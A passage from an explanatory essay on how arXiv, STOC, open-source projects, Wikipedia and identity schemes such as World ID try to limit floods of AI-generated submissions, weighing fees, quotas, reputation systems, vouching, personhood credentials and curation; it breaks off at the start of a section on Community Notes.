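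A deposit also does not ensure that a text is true. A reader would probably refund the deposit on a smoothly written report with a false figure, unless they checked the figure first.

John Levine raised more practical objections in *Attention Bonds* (2008), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice. Swindlers could trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits, or issue bonds from banks that never pay. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day at the time, and Levine estimated that if one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would need about a thousand times that capacity. Two dollars would also be a large part of a week's spare money for someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account. Payment systems have grown since 2008, but a uniform charge would still be harder for people in poorer countries to afford.

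### Submission fees

Flat fees can screen for quality when the reward depends on passing a review. Several economics and finance journals charge authors to submit a paper. As in Bergstrom and Gross's model, the cost of submitting discourages weak papers as long as authors can judge their own work and reviewers are reasonably accurate. A fee doesn't screen for quality on a site where the reward comes from posting.

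IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference, aimed its 2026 submission fee at prolific authors. It charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. A student with one paper could therefore submit it free, unless the supervisor was also an author on another submission.

A fee may deter few people when the possible reward is large, as in American federal courts. Opening a civil case there cost $405 in 2025, although people who cannot afford the fee can ask a judge to waive it. Suits by people without a lawyer still rose by about a third that year. For someone with a 4 per cent chance of winning, the fee is worth paying for any claim above about $10,000, ignoring the other costs of suing. A fee high enough to deter hopeless cases would also deter people with good claims and little money.

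In a 2003 experiment cited by Loder and colleagues, Kraut and colleagues tested charging people to send email. Senders who had to pay became more selective and sent fewer messages, especially when they paid per message instead of a flat rate for access. But recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. A fee may therefore reduce the volume of text without replacing the signal that readers used to get from a writer's effort.

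Curl's maintainers decided against charging a fee for security reports, partly because handling payments takes work. A quota avoids that work, and arXiv, the largest preprint server, chose one in October 2026.

### How arXiv came to limit its authors

Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers on arXiv for free. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is of scholarly interest, a much lighter test than a journal's. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth averaged about 10 per cent a year over the first eight years and 40 per cent a year over the last two. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

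The server had already tightened its rules several times:

- Since 2024, nobody could have more than three submissions in progress at once, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes.
- In autumn 2025, moderators stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. Many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the announcement that 404 Media quotes. Such papers had never officially been among the types arXiv accepted, The Decoder explains, but moderators had let some through.
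- In January 2026, new authors began to need an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address had previously been enough, Gault (2026) reports.
- In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output that they clearly have not checked.

SocArXiv, a separate server for the social sciences, instead turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). Cohen says the aim was to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy.

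Submissions to arXiv nevertheless passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month across all subjects. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

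arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### Why the total did not fall

A limit of two papers a month affects only people who would have submitted more. Suppose 24,000 people submit one paper each in a month, 4,500 submit two and 1,500 submit five, for a total of 40,500 papers from 30,000 people. The limit removes three papers from each of the 1,500, so the total falls to 36,000. If 15 per cent more people then submit papers in the same pattern, the total rises to 41,400, which is more than before the limit.

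Even the initial reduction may not happen, because most papers have several authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit, and arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate. A paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, could get round the limit in the same way if it has enough names to use.

The limit may still have had an effect despite the October figure, since the total might have been higher without it. A fairer test would compare the change from September to October with the same change in earlier years, and follow the total for more than one month.

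The limit may also give less prolific authors a larger share of moderators' time, which the total doesn't show. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so that other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. In the invented example, the most prolific 5 per cent of people submit 19 per cent of papers before the limit and 8 per cent after it, assuming they can't get round it.

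### Is arXiv rationing science?

Avasthi (2026), who disclosed that Claude had organised her complaints into a first draft, argues that arXiv's submission limit makes researchers wait for its moderators. Researchers who use AI well can now get from one result to the next in days, so the most productive reach the limit first. A laboratory may have three papers ready after two years' work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so authors also have a reason to hold back unusual work that a moderator might reject. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to act against the few authors who cause the trouble, and to use AI to check papers against their data and code.

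Her strongest point is that the limit is poorly targeted. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, but a mathematician working alone has the same allowance as an author in that category. Co-authors can also divide submissions among themselves, which makes this worse. A laboratory or paper mill with three papers can ask a second member to submit the third, but someone who works alone has to wait until the next month.

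However, moderators' time limited the flow of papers before October too. Without a quota, papers wait in a queue, and authors who submit the most take up the most places in it. Checking papers faster is an alternative to both the quota and the queue, but it depends on whether software can judge papers reliably. A two-month delay for a few productive authors is acceptable if arXiv uses the time to find out, but it is harder to justify if the temporary quota becomes permanent. Avasthi notes that the announcement contains no criteria for lifting the quota.

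### STOC's public submissions and videos

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that limit each author to five papers. The limit applies to every author, so a group can't avoid it by changing who submits. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says the conference changed its rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

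The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The limit of five papers per author is generous, because about 1,000 people could produce all 1,665 without exceeding it if the average paper has three authors. Many of the results in the additional papers may be correct and important.

The other two rules are more interesting because they address whether authors understand their own work. An author who doesn't follow the proof needs longer to prepare a clear explanation, just as an indifferent applicant used to need longer to write a job letter. But AI can write the script, so a fluent talk is weaker evidence of understanding than answers to unexpected questions. Publishing every submission puts authors' reputations at risk even when the conference rejects their papers, which should deter established researchers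 more than unknown authors.

### Exclusion, extra accounts and quality

| Measure | Who loses access | Do extra accounts defeat it? | What it screens for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational postage | People with slow computers and people who send a lot of legitimate email | No, but hijacked computers do | Volume |
| Refundable deposit | People without spare money or a bank account | No, because each account has to put down its own deposits | Whether readers think a text was worth their time |
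| Quota | Productive people, especially those who work alone | Yes | Volume, and quality only if people submit their best work |

A quota may improve quality, as Boboris hopes, by leading authors to submit only their best papers. If an author has five papers that deserve 9, 7, 5, 3 and 2 out of 10, and submits only the best two, the average rises from 5.2 to 8. But an author whose five papers all deserve a 2 can still submit two of them every month. Moderators have rejected a growing share of papers since 2023, according to a graph that arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, shared with Data & Society.

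Of the three, only a deposit directly separates careful senders from careless ones, but it is also the hardest to run. arXiv's one-year ban works much like a deposit, without the payments. Authors risk losing their right to submit and keep it if they have checked their work, so the ban burdens a careful author in Ghana no more than one in Boston. It applies only where there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that do not exist and a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

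With such a strict standard, moderators are unlikely to ban many careful authors by mistake, but a careless author can avoid a ban by running a quick check for invented references and deleting the chatbot's remarks. The threat of a ban is also weaker for anyone who can return under another name. The endorsement rule makes returning harder, because a new account needs an established author to vouch for it.

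## Reputation systems and proof of personhood

A reputation system keeps a record of past conduct and uses it to decide whose texts people read, trust or check. arXiv uses a simple one when it bans careless authors for a year. Suppose a program's maintainers receive 40 proposed changes a week, and a full review of each takes an hour. They give 25 of them a 15-minute check because the authors' earlier changes were good, ignore five from people who have repeatedly wasted their time, and fully review the other ten, which come from newcomers. They then spend about 16 hours a week on reviewing instead of 40, ten of them on newcomers' changes, and don't have to work out who used AI.

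This saving depends on past conduct predicting future conduct well, and on each record belonging to one person who can't get rid of it.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a community whose members can change their names for free. When two members meet, each gains 1 if they treat each other well. Someone who cheats a well-behaved partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see how each name's user has behaved under that name, but not who is using it.

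If nobody could change names, members could punish known cheats and everyone would have a reason to behave. With free names, a cheat can return looking like a newcomer, so the community has to make being a newcomer unpleasant. In a simple version, established members cheat each newcomer once, and newcomers put up with it to become established. The table shows what an established member gains over the next three meetings with other established members:

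| Behaviour | If members trust newcomers | If newcomers pay dues |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one name and behaves well | 3 | 3 |
| Cheats every time and changes name after each meeting | 6 | 2 |

The dues make good behaviour worthwhile, but honest newcomers suffer for what other people might do. A newcomer loses 1 at the first meeting, and the two people together gain 1 instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large community where names are free and people occasionally make mistakes. If members distrusted newcomers only when someone had just misbehaved, for example, one malicious person or one accidental click would be enough to bring the distrust back.

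A fee for each new name would also deter cheats, and members could then trust newcomers who had paid. But it would keep out people who had little to gain from joining. Most websites restrict newcomers in other ways, such as by limiting how much a new account can post or by having a moderator review its first few messages.

Distrust can also discourage people from joining. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 turned out to be making up her story. The group began verifying that its members were parents, and the suspicious atmosphere drove some newcomers away. Open-source maintainers face a similar trade-off. In the talk that Brockmeier covered, an audience member said that security reports to their project had risen by 600 per cent, although it had never paid a bounty. Stenberg replied that every way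 to limit reports also makes it harder to submit them.

### One person with many names

When names are free, one person can also use many at once. If a mail provider blocked senders after 20 complaints, somebody with 20 accounts could get anyone blocked. The accounts could also praise one another until they all had good records.

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Douceur, uses that name for an attack in which one participant poses as many. It showed that such attacks are always possible in computer networks with no central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that every participant has about the same computing power. A network could test whether 20 accounts are run by 20 separate computers by asking them all to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment. Someone with a computer 20 times as fast as the others would pass this test, as would someone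 who rented 20 computers. The alternative is to have an authority that everyone trusts certify that participants are distinct.

### Vouching on Ghostty and arXiv

A community can also rely on its existing members to decide whom to let in. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool for this, which he uses on his own open-source project, the terminal program Ghostty. Writing as mitchellh (2026), in *Vouch*, he explains that understanding a program well enough to change it used to take so much effort that few unqualified people tried. AI has removed that barrier. His replacement works as follows:

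1. The project keeps a text file of the usernames its maintainers vouch for. A minus sign before a name means that they have denounced that person, and they can add a reason, such as "Submitted AI slop".
2. When somebody proposes a change, a program looks for the author in the file. It automatically lets through bots and people who already have permission to edit the code.
3. If the author's name is missing, the program can close the proposal before anyone reads it. A project can also choose to block only the people it has denounced.
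4. To let a newcomer in, a maintainer writes "vouch" under that person's post, and the program adds the name to the file.

Each project sets its own criteria. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes Hashimoto's explanation, "I'm not the value police for the world".

Turning away strangers this way takes none of the maintainers' time, but newcomers still have to persuade a maintainer to vouch for them, usually by writing an introduction. Reading one takes a minute or two, compared with an hour for a proposed change, so the maintainers save time even if they read every introduction. But AI can write introductions as easily as it writes job letters, so maintainers can learn little from them about who would be a good contributor.

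Projects can also use one another's lists, which spares good contributors from starting again everywhere but spreads mistakes. If each of 20 projects independently vouches for 2 per cent of careless applicants by mistake, a careless person who tries all 20 has a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one vouch. If that vouch counts everywhere, the person gets into all 20. Requiring two vouches would cut the chance to 6 per cent, but good newcomers would then need two as well. If projects share denunciations, a quarrel with one maintainer could exclude someone from every project that uses the list.

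*Show HN*, a post by the programmer rosslazer on the forum Hacker News, describes a scoring system that combines these lists from across GitHub. Vouches from popular projects count for more, so nobody can earn a high score by setting up empty projects that vouch for one another. However, the system measures a project's popularity by how many GitHub users have starred it, and someone with enough accounts could fake that too.

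More than 3,000 GitHub users starred Vouch in its first eleven days. The stars show how many programmers wanted such a tool, but not whether it works. A better test would compare the time Ghostty's maintainers spend on each accepted change before and after they adopted Vouch, and count how many first-time contributors still get a change accepted.

arXiv's endorsement rule has a longer record. Monthly submissions have kept growing since arXiv tightened it in January 2026. They might have grown faster without the rule, but it affects people only when they join. An author who already has an endorsement can use AI to write as many papers as arXiv's other rules allow.

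### Good names that AI can earn

Requiring newcomers to earn trust deters cheating because a lost reputation takes work to replace, but AI can do much of that work. If members trust an account after 20 useful contributions, and each takes two hours, earning that trust takes 40 hours. With an AI agent that needs five minutes of supervision per contribution, it takes 100 minutes of a person's time. One person could then build up 20 trusted accounts in less time than one used to take.

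People have already shown how much damage a trusted account can do. In 2024, a programmer discovered a hidden entrance for attackers in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. The account that planted it, "Jia Tan", had gained the other maintainer's trust by making useful contributions for about two years. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI agents could run many such long schemes at once, though they call this speculative. Buying accounts is faster. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground business of registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022.

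Twenty useful contributions help a project even if their author made them only to earn trust and later abuse it. If the worst the author can then do is post a poor answer on a forum, the community may still benefit overall. The good contributions couldn't make up for the risk in XZ Utils, where one bad change could have exposed a huge number of computers. Someone also had to spend time reviewing the good changes.

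It takes even less work to imitate a source that people already trust. The economist Gans suggests that publishers calculate a hash of each image they release and put it in a signed public record. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so a reader's software could use it to check that an image came from that publisher. The same method works for text. It protects a publisher's reputation from impostors, but an article that passes the check can still be wrong.

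### Real people without real names

Facebook required people to use their real names to stop them from discarding bad reputations. Ford (2015), in *Let's verify real people, not real names*, agreed with the company that people often abuse anonymity, but opposed its solution. Ford and Strauss (2008) had argued earlier that the trouble comes from disposable accounts rather than anonymity itself. A person who can have only one account on a site has a reputation to protect there, even if nobody knows their name.

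Friedman and Resnick had proposed something similar in 2001, called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An independent body would give each person one pseudonym for each community, unrelated to their real name. This is an early version of what people now call proof of personhood. The scheme removes the main reason for treating newcomers worse until they build a reputation, because a new account can't belong to someone the community has already banned.

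Proof of personhood helps newcomers less when readers doubt their ability. Friedman and Resnick's model is about whether people have a reason to behave well, but a well-meaning beginner can still send a bad change to Ghostty. Proof of personhood would therefore only partly prevent the outcome Kuhle predicts, in which readers ignore newcomers altogether. It also makes mistakes harder to escape, since someone banned unfairly can't start again with a new account. Bans that expire, like arXiv's, matter more where people have only one account.

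The difficult part is making sure nobody enrols twice. One method is to scan a body part that differs from person to person and compare the scan with earlier ones. World ID does this with the iris, the coloured part of the eye.

A second method relies on governments, which already try to give each citizen only one passport or tax number. European Union countries have to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and British Columbia issues a digital "Person Credential". But an official digital identity may reveal too much for this purpose. When Estonians sign contracts online with their national identity card, for example, the signature shows who signed. Programmers have built prototypes that turn an official document into a credential proving only that the holder is a person.

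The remaining method relies on people meeting or knowing one another. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone who turns up receives one pseudonym. The parties all happen at the same time, so nobody can attend two and collect more than one pseudonym, and the organisers don't need documents or scans. In Proof of Humanity, an online register, existing members vouch for new ones. It had about 17,000 members in 2022, so personal vouching has so far worked only on a small scale.

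### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues describe how to make such a credential private. Suppose Maya wants to join an anonymous forum, and her country's tax office issues personhood credentials. Designs vary, but one works like this.

Maya's phone creates a secret number. The tax office checks that she has a tax number and hasn't already received a credential, then signs the secret number cryptographically without seeing it. She does this once, then renews the credential when it expires.

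When Maya joins the forum, her phone combines the secret number with the forum's address to calculate a pseudonym, such as 7F3A. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that 7F3A comes from a secret number that the tax office has signed. The forum's operator can check the proof but doesn't learn the number or Maya's name.

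If Maya tries to open a second account, her phone produces 7F3A again and the forum can refuse. If the forum bans her, she can't return with the same credential. On a shopping site, the same calculation gives an unrelated pseudonym, such as C21B. Even if the forum, the shop and the tax office compared their records, they could not work out from the credential that 7F3A and C21B belong to the same person.

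Adler and colleagues want several organisations to issue credentials, so that no single organisation can decide who gets to take part. Each would give a person at most one credential. With five issuers, a person could open five accounts on a site that accepted all of their credentials. That is still a useful limit, because at one comment per account, the student who submitted 7.7 million comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 could have submitted only five.

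The proposal depends on issuers being honest as well as careful, because a dishonest one could create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. Adler and Hitzig had an interest in the subject because they worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World ID. The paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

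### World ID's enrolment and legal disputes

World ID is the largest attempt to put proof of personhood into practice. At a shop or event, a device called an Orb photographs a person's eyes and face and turns the irises into a code. Software compares this code with those of people already enrolled. If none match, the person gets a verified World ID on their phone. The project has usually given people some of its own cryptocurrency for enrolling.

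World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. By July 2026, it had verified more than 18 million, according to Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World. That is about 0.3 per cent of the roughly six billion people online. World has aimed for a billion users, which would take more than 180 years at the rate it grew between those two dates.

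Eightco also reports that more than 39 million people had joined, but over half of them had not visited an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported the same gap in April 2025, when 26.1 million people had a World ID but only 12.35 million had a verified one. Only the verified figure is relevant here, because a person can open an unverified account without showing it is their first.

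People do not seem to use World ID very often. Eightco counts 475 million proofs since 2023, or about 26 for each verified person. This may change as more services accept it. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the dating app Tinder is bringing a test from Japan to the United States, and that World is offering musicians a way to reserve concert tickets for verified people. But EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human. Only about 1.1 million of the people enrolled were in North America, so most American Tinder users would have to do this first.

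Several governments have objected to the scans. By June 2025, Spain and Hong Kong had banned World's operations and Germany and Argentina had investigated them, according to Fortune (2025). Tools for Humanity planned to return to Spain in February 2026, opening a location in Barcelona and offering rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2026), responded with a formal warning. MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that the company then postponed its return.

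In October 2025, Colombia's regulator went further and ordered World to close permanently, and in June 2026 it rejected the final appeal (Moss, 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*). The regulator ruled that people had not consented freely, because World had offered them money for their scans. It also ordered World to delete the iris codes. Nearly two million people had registered there, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*.

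The dispute over what counts as anonymous data is harder to settle than the one over payment. Tools for Humanity says it anonymises the data as soon as it leaves the Orb. Its system splits each code into pieces that separate parties compare, so no one party sees the whole code. The company also told the AEPD that it doesn't aim to identify anybody. The AEPD replied that the code is meant to establish whether a particular person has enrolled before, which suggests that it is biometric data and needs stronger protection. Colombia's regulator likewise held that encrypting or splitting the data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single a person out.

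Any system that scans bodies to prevent double enrolment must be able to single people out in this sense. Better encryption can reduce the damage from a leak, but it can't remove the regulators' objection. Deleting the data would weaken the system. If World deleted the Colombian codes but left the IDs working, those people could enrol again in another country and each hold two IDs. The AEPD faults the company for not showing that the scans are necessary and proportionate, which includes considering methods that don't use biometrics. Its warning does not rule out iris scanning altogether, but the company may find it difficult to meet this requirement if a passport or a tax number would do.

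### A verified person who posts AI text all day

A retired teacher who has a verified World ID and has given popular answers on a gardening forum for ten years could set up an AI agent that posts 200 answers a day in her name. A moderator who spent a minute on each answer would need more than three hours a day to read them.

The teacher passes the personhood check because she is a real person with one account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand over their only verified account to an AI, and they don't expect credentials to rid a site of AI text. They argue that one such account does less harm than a thousand, since a single account can't make it look as if a thousand people agree. The forum could forbid AI agents, but it would have trouble enforcing the rule. An account active day and night would look suspicious, but the teacher can tell her agent to stop at night.

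Biometric Update reports that AgentKit, which World introduced in March 2026, lets AI agents work on behalf of verified people. A website can then find out that an agent works for a real person, but that doesn't show whether the person has read what the agent posts.

The teacher's reputation doesn't stop her either, at least at first. If one answer in ten is wrong and other members take a week to notice, she will have posted 140 wrong answers by then. Her good record makes the delay longer, because people rarely check someone they trust. A reputation system therefore stays accurate only if someone checks trusted members too. A moderator who checked ten of her answers at random each day would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day.

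Proof of personhood does help the forum limit how much the teacher posts. A forum can't enforce a limit of ten answers a day if anyone can open new accounts, but it can if each person gets only one. The teacher would then have to choose ten answers, and might read them first. But she could also let the agent post the first ten it writes. If 10,000 members did the same, the forum would still receive 100,000 AI answers a day.

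The limit would do harm if the agent's answers were better than most members' own, because gardeners would then lose 190 good answers a day. The forum can find out whether they are better only by having a person or software check them, since neither a World ID nor a ten-year record shows how good an answer is.

### Privacy, exclusion and rented credentials

One fear about personhood credentials is that they will gradually become identity checks. The design Adler and colleagues propose prevents sites from using the credential to link a person's activity across sites, but sites can still do so in other ways, such as through an email address or browser settings. A dishonest site could also tell people it needs a photo of their passport to renew the credential. If some verified people continue to abuse sites, others may feel pressure to reveal more about themselves to show they are trustworthy.

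An authoritarian government could also refuse credentials to its critics, whose posts would then be easy to dismiss as the work of bots. To limit this risk, Adler and colleagues mainly propose having several issuers and making credentials optional. Having several issuers helps only if the government can't control or exclude the others. Making credentials optional may not help much either. Adler and colleagues argue that if trustworthy AI agents can easily prove that a person is behind them, people will suspect the agents that don't. The same could happen to people who prefer not to verify themselves. A site could reduce the pressure to verify by asking only accounts with large audiences for proof, so that ordinary members without a credential would not stand out.

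Other people would like a credential but can't get one. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Refugees may lose access to their documents, and older people may struggle with the technology. A system with several ways to enrol would exclude fewer people than one that relied on passports or Orbs alone. It could even help people without papers use services that now demand an identity document. Sites could also require credentials only for extra features and leave basic services open to everyone. But the fewer features require a credential, the less protection a site has against people with many accounts.

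A person can also sell or lend a credential. Bot operators already get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, by paying people a fraction of a cent to solve them. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" if a site lets one credential verify any number of accounts. If the site allows only one account per credential, someone who rents out that account can't have another there. This deters people who want to use the site, but not those who don't. Issuers can also make credentials expire quickly or ask holders to prove again that they are the original owner. Frequent checks make renting harder but inconvenience everyone else.

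Renting verified accounts would probably be too expensive for ordinary spammers. If an account costs $5 a month to rent, and each message earns as little as Storm's pharmacy advertisements did, the spammer has to send about 640,000 messages a month to cover the rent. A modest limit on messages per account would make this impossible. But fraud can earn far more per message. A thousand rented accounts would cost $5,000 a month, which a fraudster who gets $2,000 from each victim could cover with three victims.

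## Selection by trusted people

Someone has to read a text to judge it, whoever wrote it. In curation, a person whose judgement readers trust reads it once on behalf of many others. Newspaper editors, forum moderators and bloggers who recommend links all do this.

### An hour of an editor's time

Suppose an editor spends an hour reading 20 poor texts and rejects them all. If 1,000 readers would otherwise have spent two minutes on each text, the editor has saved them 667 hours. Even if they would have given up on each text after ten seconds, the editor has saved them 56 hours. This is a way round premise 3, because a few people's checking can protect everyone who relies on them.

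A selector's mistakes also affect every reader who relies on the selection. Suppose a good text takes two minutes to read and is worth ten minutes of a reader's time, so each reader loses a net eight minutes if the selector wrongly rejects it. If four of the 20 rejected texts were good, the 1,000 readers would lose 533 hours by missing those four and save 533 hours by skipping the other 16.

Curators can also use one another's work. Next, a French technology news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), so one judgement about a site helps editors with about 14 references on average. In *IA et faux médias* (2026), Truong announced that Next and Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, were using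 a moderation tool to protect the encyclopedia from such sites. However, someone has to keep the list up to date, and a site listed by mistake could lose its references across the whole encyclopedia.

An editor who accepts submissions still has to look at all of them. Suppose 20 arrive each day and two are worth publishing. At three minutes each, the editor spends an hour a day, or 30 minutes per published text. If AI raises the number to 200, of which four are worth publishing, the editor needs ten hours a day, or 150 minutes per published text. Until the editor gave up, readers would see only that they were getting four good texts a day instead of two.

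A blogger who recommends five articles a week by writers she already follows has no such queue, but she is unlikely to discover anyone new. Hand-picked indexes had trouble keeping up with the web long before LLMs. In the 1990s, Yahoo's staff and the volunteers of the Open Directory Project sorted websites by subject. Search engines covered far more pages, and the two directories closed in 2014 and 2017.

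### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

A newspaper could benefit from AI fakes even if they make readers trust it less. Suppose AI raises the share of misleading pictures from 1 to 2 per cent in a careful newspaper and from 10 to 30 per cent elsewhere. Readers have reason to trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage grows from 9 to 28 percentage points.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, working with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a German daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94 per cent of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other had to name the countries that the pictures showed. The AI group got 28 per cent of answers right, barely better than guessing among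 the four options, while the other group got 88 per cent right.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in news sources, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by about 0.05, although Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1 in the 2025 version of the paper.

The researchers could also see what about 6,000 of the participants did afterwards. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more often than the other group, or about one extra visit every nine days. The effect then faded, and from the sixth day it was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of people still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, because about a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues estimate this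 is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

The retention result rests on about 35 subscribers in a group of some 3,000, and it concerns keeping existing readers rather than finding new ones. Heavy readers visited more after the AI quiz, but light readers did not, and people were no more willing to pay than before. The quiz used pictures, so AI text might have a different effect. One of the researchers works for the newspaper. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. The experiment therefore suggests only that people who already rely on a good newspaper may be more likely to stay with it when they realise how easily they can be fooled.

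### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia relies on volunteers rather than paid editors to check one another's changes, usually after publication. They used to judge a stranger partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Sage Ross of Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students edit the encyclopedia, says that AI "really breaks down those signals". According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross finds that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when matching a particular claim to a particular source. An editor can find these errors only by opening the source.

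Deleting an English Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. If six editors each spend ten minutes on it, they spend an hour in total on a page that may have taken seconds to generate. In August 2025, the site's editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-generated articles immediately. heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that a leftover chatbot remark, such as "Here is your article about…", is sufficient reason because it suggests that the submitter did not even proofread the page. References to works that do not exist are also sufficient.

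Like arXiv's ban, speedy deletion misses people who remove the obvious traces of AI use. Wikipedia's editors have since tightened the rules twice. A guideline of 24 November 2025 told people not to use AI to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 to prohibit AI-generated text in existing articles as well, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. People may still use AI to copy-edit their own writing or to translate from a language they know well enough to check the result.

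A further guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, lets editors remove a whole series of past contributions without reviewing each one if the contributor has a history of AI use. The person must have been blocked, have stopped editing or have agreed to the clean-up, unless other editors reach a consensus that removal is justified. The timing and pattern of the contributions must also match edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone can restore a passage, but only after checking its sources and taking responsibility for it.

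When volunteers remove AI-written text from an encyclopedia without checking it, the work of checking moves to whoever wants the text back. If someone adds 300 AI-written passages and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 75 hours. If volunteers remove them all and other editors want 20 back, those editors need only five hours to check them. But the encyclopedia loses any accurate passages that nobody restores.

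The best figures on the effect of such rules come from Wiki Education's student programme, which began telling participants in mid-2025 never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. It runs their work through the AI detector Pangram and removes flagged text from live articles. A student who wants the text restored must confirm every claim and quote the source passage that supports it. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of added text that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10 per cent. Some students may have become better at disguising AI text, and Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much the detector misses.

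Korean Wikipedia, which has fewer contributors and more gaps to fill, took the opposite approach. One of its editors built WikiVault, an AI tool used mainly to translate articles from English, that visibly tags every edit made with it. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that only 55 people used it in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27 per cent of added content. Most were experienced editors. Their articles were longer and attracted more readers, but also carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include. Eventually the community could not review articles as fast as the tool's users produced them, so it organised extra reviewing and then limited use of the tool.

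### A minute for every 50 words

In March 2025, LessWrong, a discussion site with many posts about AI, set a rule for AI-assisted writing. As a rough guideline, writers who use AI should spend at least one minute on every 50 words. They should also leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

At an average reading speed, 50 words take about 13 seconds, so an author who follows the rule spends nearly five times as long on a post as any one reader. That restores the "implicit contract" that the Surfing Complexity blogger described. But moderators can't see how long an author spent, so they have to infer it from the text. OpenWrt, which makes software for internet routers, drafted a looser rule that a participant posted in *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?*. It prohibits AI content without human oversight, which is just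 as hard for moderators to observe, and makes contributors responsible for accuracy.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

The social network X leaves selection to a crowd. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide everything, so X uses a formula that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In outline:

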